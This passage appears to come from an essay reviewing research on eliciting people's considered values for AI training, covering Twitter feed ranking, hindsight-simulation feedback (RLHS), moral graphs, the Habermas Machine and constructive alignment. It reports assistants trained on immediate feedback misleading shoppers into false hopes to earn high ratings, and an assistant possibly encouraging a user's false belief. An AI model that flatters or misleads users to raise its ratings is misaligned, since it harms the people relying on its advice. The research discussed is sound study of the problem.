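| Writer's hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed overall, but liked its political tweets slightly less. If people's opinions of tweets followed a bell curve, they would prefer a political tweet from the algorithm's feed to one from the chronological feed in about 45% of random pairings.

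Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm's feed made people spend more time on the site. That doesn't show that political tweets hold people's attention against their wishes. The experiments measured total time, which could have risen because of the non-political tweets, and no one compared a person's time on each tweet with her own answers. Engagement also doesn't mean approval, since someone may reply to an insult because she hates it.

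The survey answers are only a rough stand-in for considered values. People gave them after reading a tweet, without new information or a chance to see how a different feed would affect them, so the answers are closer to momentary preferences, though probably more deliberate than a pause while scrolling. Participants may also have tired of answering questions about some 20 tweets. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Some may have been judging tone, and so answered "no" to an angry tweet about a real scandal even though they would be glad to have learned of the scandal.

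Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of the roughly 20, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Asking people what they want therefore reduced one distortion and may have strengthened another. A person who sees attacks on her opponents but few on her own party will find it easier to believe that her party is right. The result might differ with a larger choice of tweets, since the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in the study for engagement. When the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell and tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

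### The case for trusting behaviour

All three comparisons treat the later or more deliberate standard as closer to what people really value. Someone who thinks behaviour is better evidence can object that people give up their time to read Twitter, but lose nothing by telling a researcher that they would like less anger. They may say what makes them look sensible, to the researcher or to themselves, and then go on reading what they enjoy.

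Milli and colleagues describe work by Amanda Agan and others, who found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference showed people more from their own political party. Milli's team suggests that favouring one's own party may be more deliberate than favouring one's own race or religion. But shame would produce the same contrast, since many people would be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they prefer posts from their own race, and few mind admitting that they prefer their own party. If shame is the explanation, the Facebook answers were less biased than people's behaviour because people were hiding a preference, not because they had reconsidered it.

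Regret has a similar weakness as evidence. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to an ex-partner may know that it could go badly and decide to take the risk. If the ex-partner blocks her, she will probably wish she hadn't sent it, but that doesn't make the decision a mistake by her own standards. One user told Claude, "you made me do stupid things". That may be true, but a person might also prefer to believe this about a message she chose to send.

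These are good reasons not to treat every later statement as a considered value, but weaker reasons to treat behaviour as one, because the person who sent the message may have acted on a false belief that Claude had encouraged. Shame can also express a person's values. Someone who is ashamed of how long she spends reading insults may feel that way because she cares about being fair to people. To tell whether she does, an observer needs to know whether she would still be ashamed if no one were watching.

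Some behaviour is better evidence of what people value than other behaviour. Twitter let users switch to a chronological feed, and a person who tries both feeds and returns to the algorithmic one gives better evidence than a person who pauses at an angry tweet. Likewise, if someone regrets sending a message Claude wrote but asks for another the next week, when she still clearly remembers how the first turned out, her regret may have been about the outcome and not about relying on Claude.

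Yet people can repeat what they would rather not do. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users called Claude their only or main emotional outlet. About half of these users said the pattern was a problem but continued it. Their behaviour fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but it also fits people who exaggerate their misgivings because they are embarrassed to rely on a machine.

A third possibility is that both the behaviour and the statement are sincere. Some of these users said they had no one else to talk to. Such a user may prefer talking to Claude over talking to no one, and talking to a friend over both. A company that counted only visits would conclude that this user wanted more time with Claude.

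## Trials of methods for eliciting considered values

Neither people's actions nor their answers to questions reliably reveal their considered values, so researchers have tried changing what people know, or what they have to think about, before they answer.

A method for eliciting considered values may only change people's answers. People may repeat the new answers a month later, but a false belief can also last for years. It is much harder to measure whether the method brings answers closer to people's considered values.

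### Judging advice by what came of it

Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can make her guess too hopeful. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a conversation. A language model simulates what the user does after the conversation, such as buying a television, and what comes of it, such as finding that the television lacks a feature she needed. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

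Write U(s) for how well things go for the user if the world is in state s. An immediate rating reflects

Σ b(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability she gives to s after talking to the assistant. A hindsight rating reflects, on average,

Σ w(s) U(s),

where w(s) is the probability that the simulating model gives to s. An assistant can raise the first sum by making her too hopeful. It can't raise the second that way, provided the simulating model doesn't read the assistant's claims. The simulation may be wrong, but misleading the user won't make it wrong in the assistant's favour. In principle the method should also work against hopes that the user brought with her, since it replaces her forecast wherever it came from.

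Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played both the customers and the raters. Buying an item without the feature the customer required scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. In one shopping test, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase score of −0.71. Training on feedback given in hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the purchase score to 0.18.

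The team then had 200 Americans each try one of two finished shopping assistants, with half using each. The researchers gave each person one item to shop for and a requirement it had to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers said whether they would keep the item or return it.

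| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The study is strong evidence that hindsight can train a more honest shopping assistant, but weak evidence about considered values, because the researchers told people what to want. The false beliefs also came from the assistant, and nobody had much reason to hope that a particular television had 8K resolution. People with their own wishes might find fault with a simulated outcome, as the students did with the paper strip that seemed to show they were ill.

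A model provided the training feedback, so the team checked it against people's judgments. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people compared two assistants, and the majority agreed with the model every time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it would happen about 5% of the time even if the model agreed with the majority in only 74% of scenarios.

Seeing an outcome also doesn't reveal what else could have happened. Liang and colleagues report a case in which two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer required, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 one was suitable, and she bought it. She would have been satisfied on learning that it had adjustable racks. Another version of the method gives the rater the facts about every option, which would reveal that the cheaper dishwasher was also suitable, but people seldom get such facts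 outside a simulation. A patient who recovers after an operation, for example, may well praise the surgeon without learning that it was unnecessary.

### Asking for the considerations behind a choice

Hindsight corrects people's forecasts but leaves their wants unexamined. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out what lay behind them. They recruited a sample of 500 people that matched the US population in age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

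A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote each participant a *values card*, a short list of what they attend to when choosing, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. For example, someone who wants to reconnect with a friend over dinner may look for a restaurant that is open and intimate, but only intimacy belongs on the card. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

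The team then studied which values people thought were wiser. They defined one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, has 85 values and 100 arrows.

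The team ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used on web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. This can raise a value that few people vote for directly. On the abortion question, the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion themselves was one the team called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the team simply counted votes. This result covers one value on one question, but it suggests that the method can make use of experience that would be outvoted in a simple count.

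Afterwards, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. Two comparison groups used pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and rated their process lower on every question the team thought relevant to legitimacy.

These ratings measure how people felt about the process. Someone who has just had an interviewer's attention may feel better understood than someone who has clicked on a list of statements, even if the interviewer misunderstood her. People whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, which counts against the worry that the chatbot replaced their views with milder ones, unless it also persuaded them. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended answers they had never picked, so a person's approval of a card written by a chatbot is limited evidence that the card explains her choices.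 Researchers could test stability by interviewing the same people again a month later, with no record of the first conversation, and asking strangers to match the two sets of cards.

Klingefjord and colleagues also asked people which values would be wise to apply to their question. People chose values from other questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The team takes this as a sign that the values generalise, but people would give the same answers if the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any question.

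The judgements of wisdom have a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote every story so that the change would sound like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They take it as evidence of coherence that the graph has only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. However, there would also be few cycles if GPT-4's stories consistently favoured some values over others and readers went along with them. A better test would give half the readers a story in which the person moves the other way. If 70% of one group approve of moving from value A to value B, and 65% of the other group approve of moving from B to A, the arrow mostly reflects how the stories were written.

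*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three people who ran the 2024 trial, extends the idea from AI systems to companies, markets and governments. It proposes *thick models of value*, which specify what sort of thing can count as a value and how values support or improve on one another. A preference ranking can record that someone puts honesty above tact. A thick model could add that she cares about respecting the person she is talking to, which explains why she usually puts honesty first and when she shouldn't.

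Edelman and colleagues argue that anyone who corrects preferences for missing information or addiction already relies on a view of what is valuable, so it is better to state that view openly. This seems right, but a fixed format can leave out something people care about. A card that lists what to pay attention to when advising a girl about abortion has no obvious place for the conviction that abortion is wrong whatever she decides. Edelman and colleagues rely on the 2024 trial for their main example and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

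### Discussion with people who disagree

An interview may draw out reasons for only one side, but in a discussion people also hear each other's reasons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people over several experiments. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised the leading one, and the system revised it.

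Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together during the mediation. This did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator, so seeing others' opinions does not by itself explain the change.

It is less clear that the new views were more considered. Group members may have changed their minds because they learned from each other, or because they enjoyed agreeing. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a comforting false belief could end up with a clear and fair-sounding statement of it. Researchers could include factual questions with known answers to see whether discussion makes people more accurate or only makes them agree more. They could also ask people for their views again months later, away from the group.

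### Asking about facts and values separately

Coyne advised having people judge accuracy and tone separately, and a developer could likewise ask raters separately what they believe and what they want. The evidence on whether this works is indirect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had people mark particular faults in AI answers, including factual errors, and judge overall quality. An answer's tone affected how many factual errors people noticed, and they were too lenient towards assertive answers. If tone can influence how people answer a separate question about facts, their wishes probably can too.

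The idea that correcting a belief can change a preference has better support. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education depended partly on mistaken popular theories, and changed when someone corrected those theories. This is some progress towards considered values, although the students may also have wanted to please whoever corrected them.

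Another approach is to ask questions that a rater can answer without knowing the facts. A company could ask the health rater how good each answer would be if the symptom turned out to be harmless, and again if it turned out to be serious. Doctors would then supply the probabilities. Suppose she gives these scores and one case in ten is serious:

| Answer | If harmless | If serious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
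| "It will pass" | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| "Get tests soon" | −2 | −20 | −3.8 |

The unwelcome answer is better by her own scores. If the company only asked her to pick an answer, she would choose the reassuring one whenever she thought the chance of a serious cause was below about 2.4%, and a hopeful rater might well think that. Unlike the statistical methods, this method doesn't require the company to estimate her belief and correct for it, because the company never uses her belief.

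Her scores may still contain hidden forecasts. She might give −60 instead of −100 to the worst case because she assumes treatment would still work if it started late, and she may assume that because she wants it to be true. The company could ask separately about late treatment, but the outcomes in that question would contain forecasts as well.

### The health question under two methods

Suppose the company instead uses hindsight, showing the rater a simulated patient whose symptom turned out to be serious. A rater who values truth now has little reason to pick the reassuring answer, so she might do so with probability 0.1. One who values comfort might still pick it with probability 0.6, because the patient had some peaceful weeks. Picking the reassuring answer would then favour the hypothesis that the rater values comfort by 6 to 1, up from 1.29 to 1 when wishful thinking could affect the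 choice, so hindsight would recover much of the difference between the two raters.

But nine in ten simulated patients would be healthy. If raters pick whichever answer worked out better for the patient in front of them, the reassuring answer wins nine comparisons in ten, because it spared a healthy person needless tests. A reward model trained on those picks would put that answer ahead by log 9, or about 2.2 points, just as it would if every rater valued comfort. Raters scoring the outcomes would favour the other answer overall, because the tenth patient lost far more than the other nine gained, but picks don't record the size of a gain or loss. The company could avoid this by asking for scores instead of picks, or by showing each rater all ten patients at once.

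A moral graph interview would ask the rater what she paid attention to. She might say that she looked for words that would let a frightened person sleep. If asked about a doctor she admires, she might add that he always made sure she knew what to do next. A card with both considerations would point to an honest answer in gentle words, which neither of the original answers offered. She might also read about a nurse who stopped soothing patients and learned to help them face bad news. If she thought the nurse had become wiser, that would be some evidence that she favors truth on reflection.

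The interview would miss the mistake of a rater who is convinced that the symptom is harmless. She can sincerely say that she cares about not frightening people over nothing. Many people would share that value and call it wise, but combined with her false belief, it leads her back to the reassuring answer. Nothing on her card is about the symptom, so nobody could find the error by reading it.

### When asking changes the answer

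Kanwal and Tran object that asking people what they value also shapes what they value. They point to research on constructed preferences, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. In their model, a person has preferences θ and beliefs b, and the world is in a state x. All three change from one moment to the next, with probabilities

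P(next x, θ, b | current x, θ, b, a, m),

where a is what the AI system does and m is how it presents information and asks questions. A question is therefore an influence on θ as well as a way to learn about it. An interviewer who brings up an admired doctor may make the rater care more about being like him, and a simulation that dwells on illness may make her care more about health.

If every method influences a person's preferences to some degree, influence alone can't be a reason to reject one. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on it instead. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, judging by the preferences she ends up with, is not too dissatisfied with the whole process. *Bounded influence* restricts how far and how fast her preferences may move compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with a human tutor. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the system does not,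 on average, add to the factual errors her preferences depend on.

Reflective endorsement is circular in the same way as earlier tests of reflection, but the other limits partly make up for this. For example, a system that convinced the rater that the symptom was harmless might leave her content for life, but it would violate epistemic integrity.

Kanwal and Tran offer a formal sketch but no experiment. To apply it, a developer would have to infer people's preferences and beliefs from what they say and do, which is very difficult given the results on identifiability. The choice of baseline also matters, because a limit on how far preferences may move protects an addict's craving as much as her love for her children. Kanwal and Tran accept that preserving someone's agency may sometimes require intervening.

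Edelman and colleagues suggest a way to tell good influence from bad. Under one account they draw on, a new value improves on an old one if the person who has held both judges that the new one corrects an error or omission in the old. Suppose the rater talks to patients who felt betrayed when a comforting answer proved false, and comes to care more about honesty. She can say what she had overlooked. If she has only read ten stories in which everyone admires an honest nurse, she may be able to say only that she now admires honest nurses. This test depends on her explanations, which can be unreliable.

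A company could also ask people to approve a method before it affects them. Someone can agree to look at test results, or to hear the best case for each side, without knowing what she will conclude. Her approval then can't result from the values she ends up with. Few people would agree in advance to read only stories that favour one side.

Advance approval works less well when people are afraid of what they might learn. A person with a lasting symptom may refuse to see her results, and her choice of method would then depend on her wish to be well. Asking whether she would want a friend with the same symptom to look would help. If she would, her own refusal probably comes from fear rather than a considered preference for not knowing.
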